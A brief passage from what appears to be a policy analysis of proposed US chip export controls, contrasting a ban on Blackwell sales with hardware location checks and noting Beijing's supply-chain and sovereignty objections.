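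When Congress moved to put the three bills into the defense bill in July 2026, Beijing called the package a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That objection applies more clearly to a ban on Blackwell sales than to location checks, which need not interrupt a lawful shipment. Location checks could, however, revive the sovereignty objection of the 1990s. Although no American official would have to enter a Chinese building, the hardware inside would send its location to a foreign company or government, and Beijing could forbid the owner to connect it.
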